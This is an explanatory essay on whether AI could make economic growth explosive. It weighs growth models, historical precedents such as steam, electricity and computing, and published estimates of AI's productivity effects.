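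Christiano proposed counting an acceleration as gradual, not abrupt, if output completes a doubling in four years before it first doubles in one year, or in eight years before it first doubles in two. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applies this test to estimates of world output since prehistory. Only two doublings appear to have come without an earlier doubling over a period four times as long. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BCE, although it had never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BCE, probably without an earlier doubling in 24,000 years.

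A doubling in the three centuries after 1300 nearly qualified, but output had fallen before it, and an earlier doubling had been fast enough to count as a warning. The Industrial Revolution is not on the list. This agrees with Hanson's finding that farming arrived abruptly and industry gradually, but both analyses rely mainly on DeLong's series, so the agreement is hardly independent confirmation. A few bad population figures could also have produced the two abrupt cases, which come from a period when the estimates are a thousand years or more apart.

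Christiano thinks a real jump could occur if a small, fast-growing part of the economy overtakes the rest, much as food from farming could have overtaken food from hunting. He applies this to an automated sector that doubles every one or two years. When it makes up 10% of the economy, it would add about 5 percentage points a year to growth, rising to about 10 points a year or two later. He still expects a four-year doubling of the economy to come first, because the automated sector would depend on the rest of the economy.

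## Why acceleration stopped, and the case that AI would restart it

World population has grown about fivefold since 1900, but income per person in the richest countries still rises by roughly 2% a year. This is puzzling if more people mean more ideas and faster growth. The usual explanation is that rising output stopped leading to larger populations, while new ideas became harder to find. Most predictions of explosive growth from AI start from this explanation, because machines that do people's work could multiply with output as people once did.

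### How smaller families broke the feedback loop

If a country doubled its workers, machines and land, it could copy every workplace and produce twice as much with the same ideas. If its ideas also improved, its output would more than double. Economists call this increasing returns to scale.

Increasing returns make growth accelerate only if higher output raises the inputs. Capital grows with output because people invest part of what they produce. In a Malthusian economy, population also grows with output, and more people find more ideas, which raise output further.

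From about 1880, families in the frontier countries became smaller even though incomes were rising. In Davidson's account, extra output then raised income per person instead of population, which broke the loop.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, test whether such a loop is strong enough to make growth accelerate by adding up how strongly output responds to each input that grows with output. In a typical modern economy, 1% more labour raises output by about 0.7%, and 1% more capital raises it by about 0.3%. On the evidence described below, 1% more research effort eventually adds about 0.32%. If all three inputs grow with output, the total is 1.32, which is above 1, so growth accelerates. If only capital and research effort do, the total is 0.62, and the loop is too weak to sustain growth by itself.

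A popular version of this history dates the break to 1960. Until then, the world economy's doubling time had been shrinking on a path that would have reached zero in the early twenty-first century. Then population growth stopped rising, and the "singularity" never came. The two dates differ because poorer countries went through the demographic transition later than the frontier did. The break in 1960 also looks sharper than it was, partly because catch-up growth had made the preceding decade unusually fast. The familiar chart of doubling times exaggerates the break further by counting years back from 2020. Counting from 2050 or 2100 brings the recent points much closer to the earlier trend line.

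### Why growth settled at a steady rate

The broken loop explains why growth stopped accelerating, but not why it stayed near 2% instead of fading. Charles Jones proposed a model in 1995 that accounts for this. Its central equation describes how research raises productivity:

dA/dt = A^φ × L^λ

Here dA/dt is the productivity added each year, and L is research effort, such as the number of researchers. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ describes how existing knowledge affects further discovery. It is positive if old ideas help people find new ones, and negative if the easy discoveries have already been made.

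Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of productivity, g:

g = L^λ / A^(1−φ)

For g to stay constant, the top and bottom of this fraction must grow at the same rate. If research effort grows at rate n, the top grows at λn and the bottom at (1−φ)g. Setting these equal gives:

long-run productivity growth = λn / (1−φ)

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) estimates these values for the United States. Research effort had grown about twentyfold since the 1930s, or a little over 4% a year, while productivity growth had stayed roughly constant. Assuming that λ is 1, the paper estimates φ at −2.1. With n at 4%, the formula gives productivity growth of 4 / 3.1, or about 1.3% a year. Capital grows alongside productivity, and in a standard model where workers earn two thirds of income, this raises growth in income per person to about 1.9% a year. The match with actual growth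 doesn't test the model, because Bloom and his co-authors chose φ to fit these figures.

With φ at −2.1, each time productivity doubles, sustaining the same growth rate takes nearly nine times as much research. The difficulty varies a great deal between fields. For computer hardware, the estimated φ is 0.8, so each doubling of performance raises the research needed by only about 15%. These increases add up over many doublings, and doubling the density of computer chips now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

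Other theories of steady growth tend to need a coincidence. With a fixed number of researchers, for example, growth would stay steady only if φ were exactly 1. At 0.99 it would slowly fade, and at 1.01 it would accelerate. Jones's model needs only a steadily growing number of researchers, which the twentieth century had. Davidson thinks it about 75% likely that population growth of this kind ultimately explains the modern period of steady growth.

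The same model predicts slower growth ahead, because the number of researchers can't outgrow the population indefinitely. If research effort grew by only 1% a year, long-run productivity growth would be about 0.3%. If research effort stopped growing, productivity growth would halve in about 26 years and halve again over the next 52. Davidson therefore considers a gradual slowdown more likely than another century of 2% growth, unless AI changes the supply of researchers.

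### Whether smaller families were really the cause

Research effort grew by about 4% a year in the twentieth century, while world population growth peaked at about 2%, so much of the increase must have come from a larger share of people doing research. Because of the demographic transition, higher output no longer led to a larger population, but the number of researchers kept growing quickly for another century.

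Davidson thinks growth would probably have kept accelerating if families had stayed large, though he accepts that ideas becoming harder to find could have been enough to stop it. In the models he examined, growth keeps accelerating through the twentieth century if population still rises with output, even with a φ of −2.1. In the same models, the demographic transition ends the acceleration even if ideas are much easier to find.

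His reply works for the twentieth century, when land mattered little, but less well for the earlier centuries in which the loop is supposed to have driven the acceleration. In the English estimates that include capital, 1% more land raised output by 0.54% before industrialisation, which leaves 0.46 for labour and capital together. Adding 0.32 for research brings the total to 0.78, and growth doesn't accelerate when the total is below 1. If ideas had always been as hard to find as they are now, the loop would have been too weak to accelerate growth in those centuries. So either ideas were easier to find before 1800, or something else sped up growth. If ideas were easier to find then, the increasing difficulty of finding them may partly explain why the acceleration ended.

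This problem does not refute the case that AI would restart acceleration, because that case requires the total to exceed 1 only after machines have replaced workers. It does remove some of the historical support, since AI would then be doing more than restoring the conditions of 1800.

### What changes when machines replace workers

Davidson imagines robots that can do any human job for less than a person costs. People could invest output in building more of them, so the supply of labour would again grow with the economy. New ideas would raise output, some of that output would be used to build more AI systems, and those systems would produce more ideas.

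If machines do all the work, production follows a very simple equation:

Y = A × K

Here K is all capital, including robots and computers, and A is now the output that each unit of capital produces in a year. If people invest a share s of output, and a share δ of capital wears out each year, then:

growth rate of capital = sA − δ

In today's economy, better technology raises the growth of capital only temporarily. Firms buy more machines until there are too few workers to use them well, and each additional machine adds less to output. If production needed no workers, this limit would disappear, and a lasting improvement in technology would raise growth permanently.

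Suppose a unit of capital produces A = 0.32 units of output a year, people invest a quarter of output, and 5% of capital wears out each year. Capital then grows by 0.25 × 0.32 − 0.05, or 3% a year. If A doubles to 0.64, growth rises to 11%. For growth to reach 30%, A must rise to 1.4.

The next table starts this economy at 3%. In the middle column, A improves by 1.25% a year, as it might with human researchers. In the last column, machines also do the research, so research effort grows with capital. That column uses an alternative estimate by Bloom and his co-authors, with λ at 0.75 and φ at −1.4. Output grows slightly faster than capital because A also rises.

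| Years after full automation | Growth of capital, A improving by 1.25% a year | Growth of capital, machines also doing research |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 3% |
| 20 | 5% | 5% |
| 40 | 8% | 9% |
| 60 | 12% | 17% |
| 70 | 14% | 30% |

Growth rises in both cases, but in this example it takes decades to become explosive. Davidson also allows a few decades for this stage, although he expects it to go much faster. The result depends heavily on how productive the machines are when they arrive. If they doubled A at the start, growth would begin at 11%.

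### How cheap digital workers would have to be

Erdil and Besiroglu argue that AI could produce explosive growth even without new ideas, if digital workers were cheap enough. They assume that an AI system needs as much computation as a human brain, which is 10^15 operations a second by one estimate. At 2023 prices, the hardware and electricity would cost about $15,000 per digital worker. Growth would then exceed 30% if people saved at least 20% of output, a rate Western countries have reached in the past.

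However, the estimate of the brain's computation is very uncertain. If the brain performs 10^16 operations a second, each AI worker would cost $150,000, and people would have to save all of their output. That cost should fall over time, since hardware that halves in price every two and a half years costs a tenth as much after about eight years.

The $15,000 also excludes the robots that physical jobs would need. An industrial robot for a task like spot welding costs around $100,000. By the same formula, adding one for every worker would raise the required saving rate to about 83%. If each robot did the work of five people, the rate would be about 36%, close to what some East Asian countries have saved.

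*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) suggests that one robot could replace five people. The robot would work almost around the clock in a job that pays a person $50,000 a year for a 40-hour week, so its work would be worth about $250,000 a year. After running costs, a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in less than six months. This could be true of the first robots, which would compete with expensive human labour. But the price of robots' work would fall as they multiplied, so the early return is a poor guide to how fast the whole economy could grow.

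### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to affect research before it replaces manual work, and argue that it could produce a century of technological progress in ten years. At the recent rate of 1.25% a year, a century of progress raises productivity about 3.5-fold. To do that in a decade, productivity would have to grow about 13% a year, an extraordinary rate but still well short of explosive growth.

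Because researchers duplicate work and ideas get harder to find, research effort would have to rise about 600-fold over the decade, or roughly double every year. Human research effort grows by 4% a year at most. They estimate that AI research effort was growing about 25-fold a year in early 2025, counting both better models and more copies of them. In their conservative scenario, it grows fivefold a year for a decade after AI matches human researchers. By the end of that decade, it would be ten million times larger, and productivity would have risen about 50-fold, equivalent to more than 300 years of progress.

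This calculation treats growth in computing power and efficiency as growth in the number of researchers. It also treats research as pure thinking, although many fields depend on laboratories, clinical trials and experiments that must be done in sequence. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could design better experiments, replace some of them with simulations and make the most progress where experiments matter least. But they also consider a less favourable equation, in which extra researchers soon have almost nothing useful to do. Under that equation, a ten-million-fold increase in research effort raises productivity growth to about 20% a year. That is still above their target of ten times the present rate, but they concede that the case is no longer clear once they allow for ideas getting harder to find. The conclusion therefore depends on how quickly extra thinking becomes less useful,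 which can't be inferred from past growth in human research for increases this large.

Automating research may not be enough to restart acceleration. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones consider an economy where machines do all the research but people still produce all the goods. If φ is below zero, as Bloom and his co-authors estimate, growth eventually falls because output doesn't rise quickly enough to support the ever larger research effort. Davidson answers that automated researchers would probably find ways to automate production too. That is plausible, but the argument then depends on robots and factories, however fast software improves.

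### Limits on the way to 30% growth

In the model of Aghion and his co-authors, automating a fixed set of tasks raises growth only temporarily, and the tasks that remain unautomated can then limit total output. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that a temporary rise can still be very large. If AI took over 90% of tasks and performed them in almost unlimited quantity, output could rise a hundredfold under one plausible assumption about how easily some tasks can substitute for others. Growth would average about 30% a year if that rise took 18 years, but only about 6% if it took 80.

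The assumption that AI workers could be added almost without limit is a strong one for the near future. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million human-equivalent workers, fewer than the American workforce of 165 million.

Energy and land leave considerable room for growth. Buildings cover about 1.5% of habitable land, and MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that solar panels on less than 2% of the oceans or deserts could supply a hundred times the energy people use now. An economy growing 30% a year would need that much energy in about 18 years if it used energy no more efficiently than today's. Materials could run short sooner, because the panels would need about 20 billion tonnes of copper, roughly three times all known and estimated deposits. People would have to mine much poorer ores or find a substitute.

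Construction speed is a tighter constraint. MacAskill and Moorhouse suppose that each automated factory can build a copy of itself in two years, about as long as a new power station or car factory takes to build now. If three quarters of the factories are copying themselves at any time, their number grows by about 32% a year. If only half are, it grows by about 22%, below the threshold for explosive growth. China, the best modern example of rapid growth in a large economy, sustained about 10% a year, even while catching up with richer countries.

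Governments could also slow the process by restricting large training runs, requiring human supervision or delaying permits for factories. Erdil and Besiroglu think this is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because the economic and military rewards would be large. They cite England's attempt to stop its industrial technology from spreading. From the 1780s to the 1840s, it banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers took out machines, blueprints and workers.

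Chip factories and data centres are much harder to hide than a blueprint, so the comparison probably understates what governments could do. But a ban would have to cover nearly every country. If a country with 5% of world output grew by 30% a year while the rest grew by 3%, it would overtake the rest combined in about 13 years.

The demographic transition is an example of an unexpected limit. Erdil and Besiroglu note that growth rose about thirtyfold between the farming era and modern times before population growth began to hold it back. Counting this as one new limit over a thirtyfold rise, they estimate a 40% chance that another appears before growth rises another tenfold. They then lower this estimate because labour and capital currently seem productive enough to pass their test for acceleration.

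### How likely explosive growth is

Davidson describes three ways to forecast growth to 2100. The "standard story" extends the steady growth of the last century, perhaps with a gradual slowdown, while the "explosive growth story" continues the much longer acceleration. In the "ignorance story", his middle position, forecasters trust neither explanation but don't rule out another acceleration.

Most experts favour the standard story. In a survey published in 2018, they expected world income per person to grow by about 2.1% a year until 2100, and none gave more than a 10% chance of growth above 6%. But the survey showed them growth figures only from 1900 onwards and didn't mention advanced AI, and they rated their own expertise at only about 6 out of 10. Forecasting models offer even less evidence, because many of them assume that growth always returns to a constant rate. In two of them, growth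 of 30% would be more than 25 standard deviations from the average, regardless of what happened in AI.

Extrapolating from the longer record gives a very different answer, but the date depends on the starting growth rate. Roodman's model gives a median date of 2043 for 30% growth, partly because it predicts that growth should already be about 7%. Davidson built a version that starts from the actual growth rate and multiplies it at each step by a change drawn at random from history. When recent data is given more weight, the median date is 2093, with a 15% chance that explosive growth never happens.

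His final probabilities combine this record with growth theory and forecasts of AI. They don't add up to exactly 100% because he rounded them.

| Growth in world income per person this century | Probability |
|---|---|
| Above 30% a year for more than ten years | 30% |
| Above 5% a year for more than 20 years, but not explosive | 8% |
| Between 1.5% and 5% a year on average | 25% |
| Below 1.5% a year on average | 40% |

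The 30% comes mainly from three judgements. Davidson gives a 45% chance that AI will be able to do any job a person can do remotely by 2080. If that happens, he gives an 80% chance that such AI would tend to cause explosive growth, and a 75% chance that no unforeseen limit would prevent it. The product of these is 27%, and he adds a little for other possible causes. He says that on another day he might have chosen any figure from 15% to 60%.

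The 45% dates from 2021, and later estimates are higher. MacAskill and Moorhouse, for instance, think AI will probably match human researchers within two decades. Raising the 45% to 90%, with the other two figures unchanged, would bring the total to about 54%. Erdil and Besiroglu similarly gave roughly even odds in 2023 of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. Progress in AI is much weaker evidence about the other two figures, because they depend on how an economy would grow without human labour.

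## The view that AI will follow steam, electricity and computers

Many economists see AI as a new tool, comparable to steam, electricity or computing, whereas forecasts of explosive growth treat it as a new kind of worker. People rebuilt whole industries around those earlier tools, yet income per person in economies at the technological frontier has grown at about 2% a year since the late nineteenth century. If AI is similar, its effect on productivity will come late, and much of it will offset shrinking gains from older technologies.

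Economists call steam power, electricity and computers general-purpose technologies. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) takes the usual criteria from earlier work: such technologies have a lot of room for improvement, suit many uses and products, and work best in combination with other new technologies. Economists now apply the term to so many things, from waterwheels to lasers, that David and Wright worry history may have been too short for that many revolutions. AI easily meets the criteria, but so does the laser, so the label is a poor guide to how much growth to expect.

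### How much steam added, and when

Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, used growth accounting to estimate how much steam added to growth in British output per worker. In this method, one technology contributes in two ways:

contribution = (its capital's share of income × growth of that capital per worker) + (its sector's share of output × productivity growth in that sector)

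The first part comes from investment, as each worker gets more of the new equipment, and the second comes from improvements in the technology itself. Between 1850 and 1870, for example, railway profits made up 2.1% of British income and railway capital per worker grew by 5.9% a year, which gives 0.12 percentage points. Railways also produced 4% of output, and their productivity grew by 3.5% a year, which gives another 0.14. Railways therefore added 0.26 points a year to growth.

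| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Steamships | All steam, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | – | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

Steam's contribution peaked 80 to 100 years after James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, and even then it was modest. On Crafts's figures, steam supplied roughly a quarter of the growth in output per worker between 1831 and 1873, which was about 1.15% a year.

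The delay was mostly due to inefficient engines. Engines before Watt's burned about 30 pounds of coal an hour for each horsepower, and Watt's burned 12.5. High-pressure engines reduced this to 5 pounds in the mid-nineteenth century, but they needed much better boilers. Steam power for a typical Lancashire cotton mill cost as much in 1830 as in 1800, but its price had fallen by more than half by 1870. Water wheels remained competitive for a long time, and steam didn't match their total power until around 1830. Early steamships had to carry so much coal that they had little room for cargo.

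These figures leave out indirect benefits. The Corliss engine, which arrived in Britain in 1861, ran smoothly enough to help manufacturers build larger factories and group them in cities. Crafts thinks including such effects would strengthen the case for a late peak. The economic historian Robert Fogel argued for a lower estimate, because investors who put money into railways would otherwise have earned a normal return elsewhere. His method includes only the second part of the formula, which reduces steam's peak contribution from 0.41 points to 0.21.

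Steam's small contribution to productivity before 1830 is consistent with the earlier evidence that coal transformed the English economy. Crafts counts engines, railways and ships, but people also burned coal to heat homes and make iron, so coal could relieve the shortage of land long before steam engines added much to productivity.

### Electricity and the rebuilt factory

Electricity took less time than steam, but it still took decades. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) reports that electric motors provided less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery in 1899 and took about two more decades to reach half. According to Devine (1983), they provided 78% by 1929, 45 years after a factory first used an electric motor.

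A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned long overhead shafts connected to the machines by belts. At first, owners used electric motors to turn sections of the old shafts, with each motor driving a group of machines. This saved some energy but didn't change the building or the flow of work. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor. Factories could then be single-storey buildings with lighter walls, because nothing heavy hung from the ceiling. Managers could arrange machines in the order the work required and change one department without stopping the rest.

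Factory owners had good reason to wait. David and Wright attribute the slow start mostly to the cost of replacing steam-age factories that still worked well. Grid power also became much cheaper in real terms only after about 1914. When firms built many new plants in the 1920s, they could design them around electricity.

Total factor productivity in American manufacturing then grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929, after three decades of growth below 1% a year. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, which suggests a common cause. Manufacturing productivity rose by 76% over the decade, compared with 22% for the whole private economy. If manufacturing made up about a quarter of private output, it accounted for most of the 22% rise.

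Electricity was only part of the cause. The United States had largely stopped mass immigration from Europe, and by the early 1920s industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher relative to prices than a decade earlier. Expensive labour gave employers a strong reason to reorganise work. The forty-year delay therefore depended partly on events unrelated to electric motors, and should not be treated as a fixed waiting period for every new technology.

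### Computing, from Solow's remark to the boom

In 1987, Robert Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". David answered that an observer in 1900 could have said much the same about electric dynamos. A few years after his article, American productivity growth picked up.

Crafts reports estimates by the economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, who applied growth accounting to computers, software and communications equipment. The table groups their figures for American businesses outside farming.

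| Source of growth, points a year | 1974–1990 | 1991–1995 | 1996–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment in computing and communications | 0.41 | 0.46 | 1.02 |
| Productivity growth in making that equipment | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Everything else | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Growth in output per hour | 1.36 | 1.54 | 2.43 |

Computing accounts for the entire acceleration after 1995. The table also makes Solow's puzzle look smaller, because computing was already adding 0.68 points a year in the period when he made his remark, more than steam did at its peak. Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, had already argued that this early contribution was relatively large. American statisticians' adjustments for the quality of computers explain part of the difference from steam, but Crafts puts this part at less than 0.2 points. He suggests that the real puzzle is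 why people expected so much from computing.

These figures are also the best support for the idea that new technologies sustain growth instead of speeding it up. Computing added 1.8 percentage points a year in the late 1990s, over four times steam's best contribution, yet American output per hour grew more slowly than the 2.8% a year that Gordon reports for 1920 to 1970, because other sources of growth had weakened. The boom faded after about 2004. If the older sources continue to weaken, AI could contribute more than computing did and still leave total growth near its usual rate.

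### Whether adoption has become faster

Countries have come to adopt new technologies much sooner after they are invented. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries and estimates an average delay of 47 years between invention and adoption. The delay shrank by an average of 4.3 years for each decade later that a technology was invented. This trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so it began long before computers.

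Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended this work to 31 technologies, with an average delay of 41 years.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger railways | 1825 | 78 years |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 years |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 years |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 years |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 years |
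| Internet | 1983 | 6 years |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 years |

The estimated adoption delays for the newest technologies are probably too short. The data on 4G end in 2023, so a country that takes thirty years to adopt it can't yet appear in them. The study also measures the spread of mobile networks by how many people live within reach of a signal, which is a weaker test than use. The short data period is less of a problem for personal computers, because the data cover about thirty years after their invention and nearly every estimated delay is under twenty. Digital technologies do seem to spread faster, but a recent invention can still spread slowly if it needs new equipment or has to become much cheaper first, as with solar power and electric cars.

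A short wait before adoption is also a poor guide to when productivity will rise. Crafts puts the longer delay before productivity rises in the leading economies at about 80 years for steam and 40 for electricity. For computing it was about 25 years, counting from the first microprocessor in 1971, or about 45 from the first commercial computers in the early 1950s. Whether the delay has shortened since electricity therefore depends on the starting point. Likewise, a 25-year delay for AI would end in 2037 if counted from the 2012 breakthroughs in neural networks, or in 2047 if counted from ChatGPT in 2022.

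### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) explains why a new technology can appear to lower productivity at first. Companies have to retrain staff, redesign jobs and write new procedures before they can use it well. This work has lasting value, but national accounts mostly treat it as a cost.

Suppose a company has 100 employees who produce 100 units a year. It assigns ten of them to reorganise its work around AI, so output drops to 90. Measured productivity falls by 10%, although those ten people are making a useful investment. The next year, the ten return to production and the new methods allow all 100 employees to produce 108 units. Measured productivity rises by 20% in a year, but it is only 8% above its original level, and part of that 8% is a return on the earlier investment.

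Measured productivity growth across the economy is too low while this hidden investment is increasing quickly. Later, measured growth is too high, because companies benefit from assets that statisticians never counted. On a chart, measured productivity dips below its true path and then rises, roughly in the shape of a J.

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors estimate that American productivity in 2017 was 15.9% higher than official figures showed, once they counted the hidden investment that went with computers and software. They infer this investment from share prices, since investors value companies with a lot of computing equipment at far more than the equipment cost, but share prices can be wrong for years at a time. The correction to the level of productivity is large, but spread over forty years it is less than 0.4 points a year, too little to explain the 1.2-point slowdown in the growth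 of output per hour after 1970.

A more basic difficulty is that a technology that never pays off would look the same in its early years as one that pays off late. Weak productivity figures are therefore compatible with a J-curve for AI but aren't evidence of one. Direct evidence that companies are reorganising would be more convincing.

### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case for applying this history to AI. By "normal" they mean that people will adopt AI gradually and can keep control of it. They don't mean that AI is minor, since they put electricity and the internet in the same category.

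Narayanan and Kapoor separate progress in AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from adoption. Methods may improve very quickly, but a product has to work reliably in a particular job, and people and organisations have to change how they work. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. In hospitals, for example, a model can do well in tests and still fail with real patients, so regulators and doctors have good reasons to be careful. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect many jobs to shift towards specifying tasks for AI and supervising it.

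Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, responded in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). They pointed out that professionals such as doctors and lawyers had started using chatbots without waiting for their institutions, and they saw no firm limit on the speed of further progress. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between trying a tool and reorganising work around it, and the history of electric motors supports that distinction. Still, the quick, informal use of chatbots differs from the 1890s, when factory workers could not bring in their own electric motors.

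Later in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with members of the AI Futures Project. Both sides agreed that AI would be a normal technology until it could do essentially everything people can do, and that such a system would not be normal if it arrived and spread soon. The history of steam and electricity is a reasonable guide to AI that helps people with some of their tasks, but a much weaker guide to AI that can replace them.

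### Two estimates from one formula

Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) estimates the gains over ten years from the first kind of AI. He multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI will improve by the average cost saving on those tasks. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel use the same framework in *AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?* (2024) and get a median estimate about ten times as high.

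Acemoglu starts from research suggesting that AI could affect about 20% of tasks. He assumes that automation will be profitable for 23% of those tasks within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks. In two experiments, on writing and customer support, AI reduced labour costs by an average of 27%. Labour makes up a little over half of total costs, so the saving is about 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over the decade, or less than 0.07 points a year. Extra investment in equipment would bring the gain in output to around 1%.

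Aghion and Bunel's estimates range from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, with a median of 0.68. The right-hand column below shows one set of inputs that reproduces the highest estimate.

| Input | Acemoglu | Top of Aghion and Bunel's range |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI could affect | 20% | 68% |
| Share of those worth automating | 23% | 80% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of costs | 53% | 57% |
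| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 12.4% |

The first two rows account for most of the difference, since each multiplies the result by about three and a half. Acemoglu's 23% is his weakest input because it comes from a study of computer vision, where a company often had to pay for a system built for one narrow job. A language model can do many office tasks with little adaptation, and its price can fall a long way in ten years. But the top of the higher range combines several optimistic inputs and assumes that companies will carry out most of the worthwhile automation. A figure near the middle seems more plausible than either end.

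Most later estimates also fall between these extremes. Filippucci, Gal and Schief estimated in an OECD paper, *Miracle or Myth?* (2024), that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 points a year to total factor productivity growth. In 2025 the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, projected that AI would raise output by only 1.5% by 2035. The AI developer Anthropic estimated in November 2025 that its current models could add 1.8 points a year to growth in American output per hour. In January 2026 it reduced this to between 1.0 and 1.2 points after allowing for tasks the models failed to complete. Anthropic has an interest in a high figure and used its own model to judge how much time people saved.

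Aghion and Bunel also used past technologies to forecast AI's effect on growth. If AI repeats what electricity did for Europe in the 1920s, it will add 1.3 percentage points to annual growth, and if it repeats the American computing boom, it will add 0.8. These comparisons therefore don't support Acemoglu's low estimate. But even an extra 1.3 points would raise 2% growth only to 3.3%, far below the 30% that counts as explosive.

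All of these task-based estimates are limited to savings on work that people already do, with AI that resembles the systems of the time. Acemoglu deliberately leaves out major changes to scientific research, which he doesn't expect within ten years. His result follows largely from treating AI as a tool for existing tasks, so it can't show that AI will remain one.

### Where the comparison may fail

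People had to work out for themselves how to use earlier technologies. It took engineers decades to make high-pressure steam practical, and managers decades to find the best layout for an electric factory. AI that can do research or exercise judgement could help with both kinds of work, including improving and installing AI itself. Computers are a partial precedent, because they took over calculations that rooms of clerks had done by hand. Ideas became harder to find despite this, but people still made nearly all the decisions about what to calculate.

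AI also needs less new equipment where people use it. Britain's railways had cost the equivalent of 30% of a year's output by 1855, and American manufacturers had to put up new buildings to get the full benefit of electric motors. An office can use AI on the computers it already has. Data centres are expensive, but each can serve customers in many countries. Office work therefore avoids one major cause of the delay in electrification. Construction, nursing and farming avoid much less of it, because AI would need robots there. Established companies may be as reluctant to scrap a working organisation as factory owners were to scrap their shafts and belts. New companies don't have that problem, and neither did new factories in the 1920s.

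The growth accounting formula allows for a large contribution from AI. Steam's contribution stayed small partly because steam capital never earned much of Britain's income, about 3.5% between 1850 and 1870. Computing capital earned 6.3% of American business income in the late 1990s. If AI replaced workers, AI capital could earn part of the much larger share that now goes to wages. If it earned 20% of income and the amount per worker grew by 20% a year, investment in AI capital alone would add 4 percentage points to annual growth.

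That share may be hard to keep high. As AI makes some tasks very cheap, people may spend less of their income on them and more on whatever remains expensive. This effect is central to Jones and Tonetti's model of weak links.

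## Whether the slowest tasks hold back growth

How much AI can add to growth depends partly on how easily people can substitute cheap tasks for expensive ones. If a restaurant's bookkeeping becomes free, doing more of it won't let the restaurant serve more meals, because it still needs people to cook and wait at tables. Those tasks are the weak links that limit its output. Conversable Economist explains that this weak-link idea is also called the O-ring theory, after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Kremer published the theory in 1993, the same year as his model of population and ideas.

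### The arithmetic of weak links

The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily one task can replace another. It is the percentage by which people increase their use of one task, relative to another, when its relative price falls by 1%. If σ is 0.3 and computing becomes 10% cheaper compared with everything else, people use only about 3% more of it, so they spend less on computing than before.

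Jones and Tonetti build total output Y from the output of each task, Y₁, Y₂ and so on, with weights α that reflect each task's importance:

Y = (α₁ × Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + α₂ × Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

With σ at 0.5 and only two tasks, this becomes much simpler:

1/Y = α₁/Y₁ + α₂/Y₂

Suppose two tasks are equally important and each stands at 100, so total output is also 100. Doubling the first task raises the total to 133. Multiplying the first task by ten raises the total to 182, and even an unlimited amount of it raises the total only to 200. The first task's share of income falls from 50% to 33% after the doubling and to 9% after the tenfold increase, so further improvements in it are worth less.

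In general, if people get unlimited output from tasks that now account for a share s of total costs, total output is multiplied by:

(1 / (1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

When σ is 0.5, the outer exponent is 1, so the gain is 1/(1−s). Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, so unlimited software would make the economy about 2% richer. Unlimited output of half the economy would double total output, and unlimited output of 95% would multiply it by 20. The largest gains come from the last few percent, since going from 95% to 99% would raise the multiple from 20 to 100.

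| Share of costs with unlimited output | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 33% | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

If σ is 1 or more, unlimited output of even one task makes total output infinite. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3 and assume that work a person could do remotely on a computer accounts for a third of GDP. They find that unlimited amounts of this work would raise output by just under 19%. According to Conversable Economist, Jones's published essay also gives 19%, but assumes that this work makes up half of all inputs. A half share and a 19% gain correspond to a σ of 0.2.

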